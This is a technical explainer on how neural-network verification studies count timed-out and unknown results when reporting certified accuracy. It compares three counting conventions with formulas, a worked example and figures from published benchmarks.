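# How Unknown and Timed-Out Verification Results Are Counted in Certified Accuracy

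## What a verifier can answer and what certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a neural network provably gives the correct answer under every small change to the input. Researchers report it mostly for image classifiers, where a small change usually means that no pixel value moves by more than a fixed amount. A program called a verifier checks one test image at a time. For some images it finds a proof, and for others it finds an altered image that the network gets wrong. For the rest it finds neither, often because its method is too coarse or it runs out of time. Some authors count these images as failures, some leave them out, and some report a range from the proved share to the share with no known failure. This choice can change the published figure for the same network by more than ten percentage points.

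### Local robustness

An adversarial example is an altered input that looks almost the same as the original but gets a wrong label. Attacks are programs that search for adversarial examples. Finding one shows that a network fails, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) gave this as a reason for verifying networks, since defences that withstood the attacks of their day often fell to later ones.

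A classifier network gives each class i a score f_i(x′) on an input x′ and predicts the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at radius ε around an input x with correct label y if it predicts y for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. This rules out adversarial examples within that distance of x. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a common ε is 2/255, or two steps on the 256-level brightness scale of each number.

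Nobody can try all these altered images one by one, so verifiers work with a single quantity for each rival class. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, define it as the smallest lead that the correct class y ever has over a rival class j:

m_j = minimum of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ within ε of x

Verifying one input x means checking whether the minimum margin m_j is positive for every rival class j. If it is, the correct class always wins and the network is locally robust at x.

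Definitions of robustness differ on which label the network must output, which affects the counting. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the network keep the label it gave the unaltered input. By that definition, a network that labels a cat as a dog and keeps that label under every perturbation is robust on that image. Tjeng and colleagues require the true label, as does certified accuracy. Under this stricter rule, a misclassified image never counts as robust, because the unaltered image is one of the inputs the network must classify correctly.

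### Three verdicts

A correctly classified image is verified if the verifier proves local robustness, falsified if it produces a valid adversarial example, and unresolved otherwise.

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) uses the same division. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool can establish that the property holds or that an input violates it. Timeouts, runtime errors and "unknown" answers form a single third group. Result tables often use the solver terms "unsat" and "sat" for the two definite answers. The solver checks whether a counterexample exists, so "unsat" means that the network is safe on that instance and "sat" means that it is not.

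A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input verified. Soundness gives the word "certified" its meaning, though actual tools sometimes return wrong verdicts. A sound verifier can be complete or incomplete. A complete verifier would settle every input if it had unlimited time, while an incomplete one may answer "unknown" however long it runs.

Li and colleagues define a verifier more narrowly, as a procedure that outputs either "verified" or "not verified". If the procedure is complete, "not verified" means that an adversarial example exists. If it is incomplete, "not verified" means either that the input is not robust or that the method was too loose to prove that it is. An incomplete procedure therefore groups falsified inputs with unresolved ones, and a reader who sees only the number of verified inputs cannot tell how many there are of each.

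### How verifiers reach a proof

Most current verifiers start with bound propagation, which takes the allowed range of each input number and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. If the resulting lower bound on each margin is above zero, the proof is done. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so a sound method can fail to prove a property that is true.

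Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels, z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, keeps only a range for each intermediate number. It computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and because it treats them as independent, it computes a range of −4 to 4 for z.

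Now suppose the margin of the correct class over its only rival is z + 3.5. The true minimum is 1.5, so the network is robust. The verifier computes a minimum of −0.5, so it cannot prove this. No input produces a margin of −0.5, so it has no counterexample either, and its answer is "unknown".

CROWN, a better method that Vorobyov and Ilyushin also describe, carries linear formulas in the original inputs through the network and would find the exact range here. It still has to approximate the ReLU, a common activation function that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Where a neuron's input can have either sign, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, which is called a relaxation. A variant called α-CROWN adjusts the slope of the lower line to tighten the result, but the gap between the lines still adds slack at each such neuron.

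Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into parts. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier splits the input region, or fixes an undecided neuron to one side of its bend, then computes bounds for each part. The property holds if it is proved for every part and fails if any part yields a counterexample. In the example above, one split is enough. With x₂ restricted to either [−1, 0] or [0, 1], interval propagation gives z a lower bound of −3, so the margin is at least 0.5 in both halves and the input is verified.

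*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially as the splitting continues. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case. In practice, verification time depends largely on how many neurons remain undecided. Tjeng and colleagues verified two handwritten-digit networks that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. For an average image, one network had about 121 undecided ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

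### Why inputs stay unresolved

Some inputs go unresolved because the verifier's relaxation is too loose. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in VNN-COMP 2026, first runs projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient-based search for adversarial examples, and then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. If the attack finds nothing and the bounds are too loose to prove the property, SuperSimple returns "unknown". Extra time would not change that answer because SuperSimple has no branch and bound.

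Verifiers that do branch can run out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that branch and bound is complete in principle but incomplete in practice because of the timeout, which was 300 or 60 seconds per query in its experiments. Tjeng and colleagues, who allowed 1,200 seconds, had made the same observation and added that a complete verifier can answer more queries if given a longer limit. A complete verifier is not always stronger in practice. On one network, theirs reached its limit on 372 images that an incomplete verifier had already certified. That network's training had been designed around the incomplete verifier, which helps to explain the result.

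Time limits vary widely and often depend on the budget for the whole experiment. VNN-COMP allows about six hours for a set of related instances. For ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days. The 2026 competition gave each of the 186 instances 116 seconds so that they would fit within the six hours. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limits branch and bound to 45 seconds per query and reports that between 1% and 5% of queries time out in its main experiments, depending on the dataset. Even with 1,000 seconds per query, the competition's leading tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unfinished on a set of networks trained to be verifiable.

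A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Standard bound propagation keeps the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear formulas on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. When they ran CROWN on a network built around such a layer, in batches of 2,048 inputs, memory use peaked at nearly 27 gigabytes.

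Some tools cannot process certain networks at all. Agate, another 2026 entrant, did not support operations whose output shape depends on the input. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling, reports "unknown" whenever a network has more than 21,201 effective inputs, the limit of its sampling method. Such an "unknown" does not indicate whether the input is robust.

Manino and colleagues measured how long eight general-purpose software verifiers run before giving up on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, their set of 912 verification tasks on neural network code written in C. Each run was limited to 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. Their counts add up to 6,278 inconclusive outcomes in 7,296 runs. More than half of these came close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds. Judging by the logs, the early ones probably occur because several tools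 give up when they meet a mathematical function they do not support. 2LS, for example, checks the code against a list of functions such as cosine and the hyperbolic tangent and quickly returns "unknown" when it finds one.

The distinction between slow and fast failures also applies to tools built for neural networks, but the proportions do not. Those tools do far better on such problems, and many of the 912 tasks concern single layers or activation functions rather than image classifiers. A longer time limit can help a run that ended at 900 seconds, but not one where the tool rejected the task at once. The printed label doesn't reliably show which happened, since one of the eight tools, CBMC, produces an error code where others report a timeout.

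### The counts behind the percentage

Take a test set of N inputs. Let M be the number that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, V the number verified, F the number falsified and U the number unresolved. Each input falls into exactly one group:

N = M + V + F + U

Certified accuracy is V/N. It depends on the verifier, the hardware and the time limit as well as the network. Most readers want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of all N inputs that are locally robust, whether or not anyone can prove it.

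Assume for the moment that every proof and every adversarial example is correct. Then all V verified inputs are robust, and none of the M misclassified or F falsified inputs is. The only uncertainty lies in the unresolved group. Let ρ stand for the share of unresolved inputs that are in truth robust, a number between 0 and 1. The unresolved group then contributes ρU robust inputs, so that

true robust accuracy = (V + ρU)/N

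The fraction of unresolved inputs that are robust, ρ, cannot be determined from a verification run, because every value from 0 to 1 is compatible with the same four counts. The run therefore narrows true robust accuracy only to an interval of width U/N. Certified accuracy sets ρ to 0, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

In a hypothetical example, a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 test images, so M = 150 and its ordinary accuracy is 85%. A verifier checks the other 850 images, verifies 600, falsifies 100 and leaves 150 unresolved. If 30 of those 150 are actually robust (ρ = 0.2), true robust accuracy is 63%. If 120 are (ρ = 0.8), it is 72%. The verifier's output is the same in both cases, and an author could report it in three ways.

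| Treatment of the 150 unresolved images | Calculation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as non-robust | V/N = 600/1,000 | 60% |
| Left out of the denominator | V/(N − U) = 600/850 | 70.6% |
| Counted as possibly robust | (V + U)/N = 750/1,000 | 75% |

The 75% is an upper bound, the share of images for which no failure was found, and authors normally report it alongside the 60%. The 850 in the middle row is the number of resolved images, including the 150 misclassified ones. The network also classifies 850 images correctly, but the two counts match only because M and U are equal in this example.

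## Counting unresolved inputs as non-robust

Most published certified accuracies count an unresolved input as zero, the same as a misclassified one. The evaluator runs the network on all N test inputs, sends the correctly classified ones to the verifier, and counts the number V for which the verifier returns a proof. Counterexamples, "unknown" results, timeouts and crashes add nothing to V. The certified accuracy is V divided by N, which includes the inputs that the network misclassified.

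### Why the figure is a lower bound

Suppose the verifier is sound. Every input it declares verified is then locally robust, so at least V of the N inputs are robust, and

V/N ≤ true robust accuracy

The argument requires no information about the other inputs, so it holds for both complete and incomplete verifiers, at any time limit, even if some reported counterexamples are wrong.

If the counterexamples are genuine too, the size of the error follows from the earlier formula for true robust accuracy, (V + ρU)/N, where ρ is the share of unresolved inputs that are in fact robust. Subtracting V/N leaves

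true robust accuracy − V/N = ρU/N

This shortfall comes only from robust inputs that the verifier left unresolved. In the earlier hypothetical example, the 60% figure is 3 percentage points too low if 30 of the 150 unresolved images are robust, and 12 points too low if 120 are.

A longer time limit cannot lower certified accuracy if the verifier takes the same steps at the same speed whatever the limit. With a 600-second limit, it then finds every proof it would have found with a 60-second limit. A verifier that adjusts its search to the limit can lose a proof when given more time. The evaluator can prevent this loss by counting the proofs from both runs.

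The same reasoning applies when an evaluator uses more than one sound verifier. The evaluator may count every input that at least one of them proves robust. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of methods for training networks that verifiers can handle, saves time by running two fast verifiers first and the slower MN-BaB only on the remaining images.

A second tool can add very little. Mao and colleagues also compared MN-BaB with a similar verifier, OVAL, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. Both tools verified 6,436 images, only one tool verified each of another 15, and neither verified the remaining 3,549. Combining them adds at most 0.15 percentage points to either tool's figure and takes much longer to run.

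With unlimited time, a complete verifier would bring V/N up to true robust accuracy, which an incomplete one may never reach.

### A benchmark with a one-minute limit

Li and colleagues applied this rule in their survey's benchmark of about 20 verification methods. They scored timeouts as "not verified", aiming "to favor efficient and practical verification approaches". They ran every method on the same 100 test images from each dataset and limited each image to 60 seconds because of their computing budget. With that limit, one method needed about a day for all 14 networks, and the whole benchmark took about two and a half months.

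The 14 networks came from seven architectures, each trained once on adversarial examples found by PGD and once with CROWN-IBP, a method that trains on a verifier's bounds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as the PGD-trained networks grew. For the smallest, with 50 neurons, two complete verifiers certified 19% of images, and 22% withstood a PGD attack. For the largest, with about 200,000 neurons, no method certified any images, although the network classified 66% correctly without an attack and 41% under attack.

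The largest network has M = 34, F = 25, V = 0 and U = 41. Its certified accuracy is 0%, the same as that of a network that PGD had broken on every image, but its true robust accuracy on those 100 images could be anything from 0% to 41%.

A strong method can also score poorly. On the same large architecture trained with CROWN-IBP, plain interval bound propagation certified 28% of images, close to the 31% that withstood PGD. Both complete verifiers scored 0%, presumably because they ran out of time.

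The lower-bound proof covers only the 100 images, not the whole test set. Extending the result to other images adds sampling error. With 19 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 12% to 28%.

### Abstention in randomized smoothing

The verifiers described so far cannot handle very large networks. Randomized smoothing can, because it treats the network as a black box and certifies a modified classifier built from it. The usual way of scoring this method goes back to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an input and returns the class that the original network f picks most often. If f picks its top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns that class everywhere within a distance of

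R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is Euclidean, not the largest change in any coordinate. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so 0.5 gives 0 and about 0.977 gives 2.

The certification procedure estimates p because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If that bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius. Otherwise it abstains. Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy at radius r as the share of the test set for which the procedure returns the correct class and a radius of at least r. An abstention therefore counts the same as a wrong label, and so does a correct label with too small a radius.

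On ImageNet, their best classifier for radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. The 18-point gap includes both images on which g is not robust and images on which the procedure could not prove it robust.

The number of noise samples acts like a time limit. Even if f returns the same class for every possible input, so that g is robust at any distance, the lower bound on p after n samples is only 0.001 to the power 1/n. The certified radius is then about 2.5σ with 1,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000. At any larger radius, the input counts as a failure even though it is robust.

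*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates the loss in certified accuracy from using n samples, across a whole test set. Under the assumptions of its theorem, the loss averaged over the possible thresholds for p is at most about z/√n, where z is 3.09 at 99.9% confidence. This bound is roughly 10 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1 point for 100,000.

More samples do not always help, however. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that gives one label inside an interval around zero and another label everywhere else. With noise added, an input at zero lands inside the interval slightly less than half the time, and any other input lands there even less often. g therefore always returns the outer label and is robust at every distance. But p at zero is barely above one half, so the certified radius there is close to zero, even if p is known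 exactly.

The lower-bound proof needs a small correction for smoothing, because each certificate can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.1%. Over 10,000 inputs, that allows an average of up to ten false certificates, or 0.1 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figure approximate, and find the correction negligible when the error probability is small. An evaluator who runs the procedure twice and accepts a certificate from either run doubles the permitted error probability to 0.2%.

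Researchers still follow this convention. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which certifies language models that detect attacks in network traffic, counts only samples that are correctly classified and certified. It reports the abstention rate separately, which helps readers see why certification failed. That rate omits some unresolved inputs, since a correct answer with too small a radius is not an abstention.

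### The same networks under three verifiers

An input is unresolved only with respect to a particular tool and budget. Mao and colleagues make this visible by verifying the same six CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 in three ways:

- Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simple range method from the earlier example.
- CROWN-IBP uses those ranges for the hidden layers and CROWN's tighter linear formulas for the final margins.
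- MN-BaB is a complete verifier that uses branch and bound, with constraints that link several neurons at once. It had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

IBP and CROWN-IBP are also the names of training methods that minimise a worst-case loss computed from the corresponding bounds. The other four training methods, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, combine interval bounds with PGD attacks to constrain the network less. All figures below are percentages of the test set. The attack combines PGD with MN-BaB's search for counterexamples.

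| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
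| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |

For the network trained with IBP, certified accuracy varies by less than two points across verifiers. For the MTL-IBP network, it ranges from 0.62% to 64.41% on the same images, depending on the verifier. The ranking of the six networks under MN-BaB is the exact reverse of their ranking under IBP.

Training explains much of the spread. In this setting, MTL-IBP gives the interval-based part of its robust loss a weight of 1% and the PGD part 99%, so training does little to keep the network's intervals narrow. Mao and colleagues also measured how many ReLU neurons can switch between active and inactive within the allowed perturbation. For the MTL-IBP network, sampling found 1.53% of neurons switching, while interval bounds could not rule out switching for 3.42%. For the IBP-trained network, the figures were 0.97% and 1.26%.

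On the MTL-IBP network, IBP verifies 62 of 10,000 test images, while 6,769 withstand the attack, which leaves 6,707 unresolved. MN-BaB proves another 6,379 images robust, so at least 95% of the images that IBP left unresolved are robust. By the shortfall formula, counting them all as failures understates the network's robust accuracy by at least 63.79 percentage points. MN-BaB leaves only 3.28% of the test set unresolved, but verifying the network took about 75 hours on a single GPU.

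Even MN-BaB gave almost no information about networks trained with PGD alone. Mao and colleagues report one such network with 88.67% ordinary accuracy, 72.41% accuracy under attack, and approximately zero certified accuracy. The certified figure is based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds per image. If those ten were a random sample, the true certification rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence.

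### The case for scoring them as failures

People usually want a certificate because they intend to rely on it, and V/N can only err by being too low. If a sound verifier certifies 64% of the images, a slow computer or a loose relaxation may have made it miss other robust images, but neither can have made it certify a non-robust one. Two research groups with different tools can also publish valid figures for the same network and images, and the higher figure replaces the lower.

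Returning "unknown" on a hard image does not raise a verifier's certified accuracy, because V stays the same and N is fixed before the run begins. A verifier that stops early on every difficult input therefore cannot score higher than one that resolves some of them.

The same concern appears in work on smoothing. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses certified robustness to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs, warns that "suppressing abstention would overstate the certified guarantee". Its tests against attackers instead make the classifier always return a label, so that abstentions don't count in the model's favor there either. Otherwise, attackers who try to reconstruct private inputs, or to copy the model from its answers, could fail merely because the model refused to answer.

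### What a low score does not establish

The main objection to V/N is that it depends on the evaluator's resources as well as on the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the figure can drop simply because the evaluator used a different kind of bound from the one used in training. Mao and colleagues complain that researchers often save computation by copying competitors' figures from earlier papers, although the verifier and compute budget differ. Even their own benchmark used different types of graphics processor for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and at 2/255, so 1,000 seconds did not allow the same amount of computation in both.

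Longer time limits reduce the problem but do not remove it. Ladner and colleagues report timeout rates of up to 14.33% for networks trained to be verifiable, even though α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per task. They grouped the tasks by running time, and one group took between 100 and 1,000 seconds. Under a 100-second limit, those tasks would also have timed out, even with the same networks.

The other objection is that people can misread the result. Scoring an unresolved input as zero is a convention, but calling it non-robust is a factual claim that needs a counterexample or a completed search by a complete verifier. Authors easily blur this distinction. Li and colleagues write "not verified" in their text, but the caption of their results table counts the same timeouts as "non-robust". *Cascading Robustness Verification* says that a robust input "might be certified as non-robust" when a loose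 method fails to prove it robust, although the method has certified nothing about it. Mao and colleagues define certified error as one minus certified accuracy, a term that can make every uncertified image sound like a mistake by the network. For the hypothetical network, a certified error of 40% would consist of 15% misclassified images, 10% falsified ones and 15% on which the verifier reached no verdict.

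*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) shows that the claim that unresolved inputs are non-robust can be false. Its test instances are robust by construction, yet verifiers time out on some of them, and do so more often when the instances are built to produce looser interval bounds. For those instances ρ is 1, so the entire unresolved share is shortfall. An accurate description of a timed-out input in Li and colleagues' benchmark would be "not verified within 60 seconds".

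## Leaving unresolved inputs out of the calculation

Some authors drop the unresolved inputs and divide the number of proofs by the number of inputs whose outcome they know. This gives the resolved-only rate:

V/(N − U)

Misclassified inputs stay in the denominator because the network has already failed on them. In the hypothetical example, the rate is 600/850, or 70.6%. The usual reason for leaving out unresolved inputs is fairness, since a timeout may be due to a slow verifier rather than a weak network.

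### The assumption behind the rate

Dropping an input still amounts to a guess about whether it is robust. The formula for true robust accuracy, (V + ρU)/N, makes the guess explicit. Substituting V/(N − U) for ρ, the robust share of the unresolved inputs, gives

(V + U · V/(N − U))/N = V/(N − U)

The resolved-only rate is therefore correct if unresolved inputs are robust exactly as often as resolved ones, and wrong otherwise.

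The substitution also shows where the rate must lie. As ρ goes from 0 to 1, (V + ρU)/N rises from V/N to (V + U)/N. The resolved-only rate is the value of this formula at one particular ρ between 0 and 1, so

V/N ≤ V/(N − U) ≤ (V + U)/N

The rate and the true robust accuracy come from the same formula with different values of ρ, so they differ by U/N times the difference between those values:

V/(N − U) − true robust accuracy = (U/N) · (V/(N − U) − ρ)

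The rate overstates robustness when ρ is lower than the rate and understates it when ρ is higher. In the example, 70.6% is 7.6 percentage points too high if 30 of the 150 unresolved images are robust, and 1.4 points too low if 120 are. The error ranges from 10.6 points too high, if none are robust, to 4.4 points too low, if all are.

More generally, if r is the resolved-only rate and t is the unresolved share U/N, the rate can be too high by at most rt and too low by at most (1 − r)t. The error never exceeds t, so the rule introduces little error when almost every input is resolved.

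It can do a lot of harm when most are not. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified a network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. They planted an artificial fire in each of 2,011 real background images. The verifier then had to prove that the network's score stays above the alarm threshold for every position, blur and brightness of the fire within set ranges. With four hours per image, α,β-CROWN proved this for 548 images, found a counterexample for 212 and timed out on 1,251. (One passage of the paper gives the number of queries as 1,698, but the counts and the average running time both fit 2,011.)

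From these counts, V/N is 27.3%, the resolved-only rate is 72.1% and the upper bound is 89.5%. The resolved-only rate could therefore be up to about 45 points too high or 17 points too low. Refaeli and colleagues publish the counts for this property but none of the three percentages, so readers have to choose which one to calculate.

### Why unresolved inputs may differ from the rest

Apart from any difference in difficulty, the two groups differ because unresolved inputs are all correctly classified, while the resolved group includes the M inputs that the network gets wrong. In the example, the verifier settled 700 images and found 600 of them robust, or 85.7%. If the unresolved images resembled those 700, true robust accuracy would be 72.9%, and the resolved-only rate would be 2.3 points too low.

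Dropping timeouts can also bias the result in either direction, because it removes the inputs that are hardest to verify. The share of those inputs that is robust may differ from the share among easy inputs. How long a proof takes depends on both the input and the network, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* relates timeouts to measurable properties of the instances.

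The wildfire experiment shows how the selection depends on the time limit. Counterexamples took 43.5 seconds on average, and proofs took 8,014 seconds. Given these averages and the four-hour limit on each query, at least 224 of the 548 proofs and at most two of the counterexamples took more than an hour. With a one-hour limit and an otherwise identical search, the resolved-only rate for the same network and images would have been at most 61% instead of 72%.

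The resolved-only rate rises with each new proof and falls with each new counterexample, whereas certified accuracy can only rise as the verifier adds proofs. If two groups publish different resolved-only rates for the same network, the higher one does not replace the lower, because neither is a bound on the network's robust accuracy.

### Giving up on hard inputs

A verifier's resolved-only rate can rise when it fails to find counterexamples. If the verifier in the example had returned "unknown" on the 100 images it falsified, the unresolved group would have grown to 250, and the rate would have risen from 70.6% to 600/750, or 80%, with no new proofs.

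The rate can rise even when the verifier proves fewer inputs robust. If it also failed to resolve 50 of the images it had verified, the rate would be 550/700, or 78.6%, while certified accuracy would fall from 60% to 55%. Dropping a group of resolved inputs raises the rate if the share of verified inputs in that group is below the current rate.

Evaluators may leave unresolved inputs out of the calculation without intending to inflate the figure. Interval bound propagation, for instance, never produces a counterexample, so unless the evaluator also runs an attack, every correctly classified input that the method cannot verify drops out of the denominator. Tools that quickly reject problems they don't support also shrink the denominator.

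An evaluator can reduce the effect by running the same attack on every input before computing the rate. In the example, an attack that broke the 100 abandoned images would bring the figure back to 70.6%. Non-robust images that the attack fails to break would still drop out of the denominator.

### Leaving out misclassified inputs as well

Some rates drop the misclassified inputs too, which leaves V/(V + F). In the example this is 600/700, or 85.7%. Robust accuracy over the test set can be at most 75%, even if every unresolved image is robust, so 85.7% cannot be an estimate of it. The 85.7% instead estimates how often a correctly classified image is robust. The bounds on that quantity are V/(N − M), here 600/850 or 70.6%, and (V + U)/(N − M), here 750/850 or 88.2%. The lower bound equals the resolved-only rate here because the example has the same number of misclassified and unresolved images.

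Comparing V/(V + F) with (V + U)/N and cancelling common terms shows when the rate exceeds the upper bound for the test set:

V · M > U · F

In the example, V · M is 90,000 and U · F is 15,000. The inequality holds easily when the network misclassifies many images and the verifier resolves most of the others.

If the verifier finds no counterexamples, F is zero and the rate is 100%, even if it has proved only one input robust. The MTL-IBP network that interval bound propagation certified on only 0.62% of images would score 100% if no attack were run.

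Multiplying V/(V + F) by ordinary accuracy converts it to a fraction of the whole test set. In the example, 85% of 85.7% is 72.9%, which is the true robust accuracy if the unresolved images are robust at the same rate as the other correctly classified ones. The product always lies between V/N and (V + U)/N, but using it as an estimate depends on that assumption.

Skipping misclassified inputs to save time does not change certified accuracy if N stays in the denominator, because those inputs can never be verified. In the example, V is 600 whether the verifier receives all 1,000 images or only the 850 that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy changes only if the evaluator divides by 850 instead of 1,000.

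Another way to shrink the denominator is to select inputs before verification and count every selected input. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for perturbations that change only a few pixels. The tool verified 2,799 of 3,189 "candidate instances", or 87.8%, with a 30-minute limit per instance on most networks. The verified share was 99.8% when three pixels could change and 86.6% when five could. Because these are shares of the candidates, they are not certified accuracies, but timeouts still lower them.

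### Undoing the exclusion

Readers can undo the exclusion if the author also publishes the unresolved share. With r and t as before,

V/N = r(1 − t)

(V + U)/N = r(1 − t) + t

*OccRob* (2023) verifies image classifiers against occlusion, where something covers part of the image. Its tables count robust and non-robust cases and list the share of timeouts in a separate column, so readers can tell how much the robust share leaves out. For a traffic-sign network with 70 ReLUs, one row has 18 robust cases, 5 non-robust ones and no timeouts, so the robust share of 78.3% covers every case. For one type of occlusion, the tool finished more than 92% of its queries. If a row had 8% timeouts and the same 78.3% rate among resolved cases, the robust share of all cases could be anywhere from 72% to 80%.

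### Circuits that the verifier could not settle

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports its robustness figures over resolved cases only. It studies circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to reproduce the whole network's output on certain inputs. The experiments extract one circuit for each batch of three test inputs by removing neurons or filters one at a time and setting them to zero.

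The sampling-based method removes a part if the circuit's output stays close enough to the network's on the batch. The provable method removes a part only if α,β-CROWN proves that the outputs stay close for every input within ε. The verifier then checks the circuits from both methods, with up to 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. A circuit is robust if, for every input within ε, its output for the correct class stays within a set tolerance of the network's. All batches consist of correctly predicted inputs, so M is zero and V/(N − U) equals V/(V + F).

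The paper reports robustness, "for fairness", only for batches on which the verifier finished checking the sampling-based circuit, probably because a timeout would otherwise count against that method when the verifier was too slow. The timeout rates were 1% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1.6% for GTSRB (German traffic signs), 1% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for TaxiNet, a set of runway images from which a network predicts a steering-related number. The counts below follow from these rates, the numbers of batches and the reported percentages for the sampling-based circuits.

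| Dataset | Batches | Timed out | Robust | Reported rate | Range with timeouts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 1 | 19 | 19.2% | 19.0–20.0% |
| GTSRB | 129 | 2 | 35 | 27.6% | 27.1–28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 46 | 46.5% | 46.0–47.0% |
| TaxiNet | 100 | 5 | 9 | 9.5% | 9.0–14.0% |

Leaving out the timeouts raised none of these figures by more than half a point. It may have lowered the TaxiNet figure by up to 4.5 points, because a low rate can be understated by more than it can be overstated. The provable method's circuits were robust on 100% of the batches, so the comparison between the two methods has the same result however the timeouts are counted.

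The 5% for TaxiNet applies to one tolerance. The paper also varies the tolerance from 0.5 to 1.2, and the published rates and standard errors imply 19 timeouts in 100 batches at the tightest setting and 2 at the loosest. The implied average timeout rate over the five settings is 8.6%, which matches the paper's figure. At the tightest setting, the reported robustness of 32.1% corresponds to 26 of 81 resolved batches. Over all 100 batches, it could be from 26% to 45%.

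In a further experiment, the paper lets the removed parts take any values that inputs within ε could produce. It compares circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero with circuits found by setting them to their average values, and leaves out a batch if the check timed out for either type. This excludes many more batches, including 31 of 100 on CIFAR-10, even though the time limit there was longer, at 120 seconds.

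| Dataset | Batches left out | Zero values: reported rate | Zero values: range | Average values: reported rate | Average values: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12 of 100 | 58.0% | 51–63% | 55.7% | 49–61% |
| GTSRB | 8 of 129 | 38.0% | 36–42% | 40.5% | 38–44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 of 100 | 46.4% | 32–63% | 33.3% | 23–54% |
| TaxiNet | 2 of 100 | 57.1% | 56–58% | 63.3% | 62–64% |

The ranges cover both possibilities for each left-out batch, robust and not robust. They may be wider than necessary, because the verifier may have settled some of those batches for one of the two types.

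On CIFAR-10, zero-value circuits were robust on 32 of the 69 remaining batches and average-value circuits on 23, which gives the reported gap of 13 points. The order would reverse if the average-value circuits were robust on at least ten more of the 31 excluded batches than the zero-value circuits. The order is also uncertain on MNIST and GTSRB. TaxiNet is the only dataset where the ranges do not overlap, so average values gave robust circuits more often on those 100 batches regardless of how the two timeouts would have ended. The provable method again reached 100% on every dataset, and no range for the other two methods goes above 64%.

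## Reporting a verified lower bound with an attack-based upper bound

An author who does not want to guess how many unresolved inputs are robust can publish both extremes, V/N and (V + U)/N, which for the hypothetical network are 60% and 75%. The upper one depends only on the known failures:

(V + U)/N = 1 − (M + F)/N

The right-hand side starts at 100% and subtracts the inputs on which the network is known to fail, with or without a perturbation.

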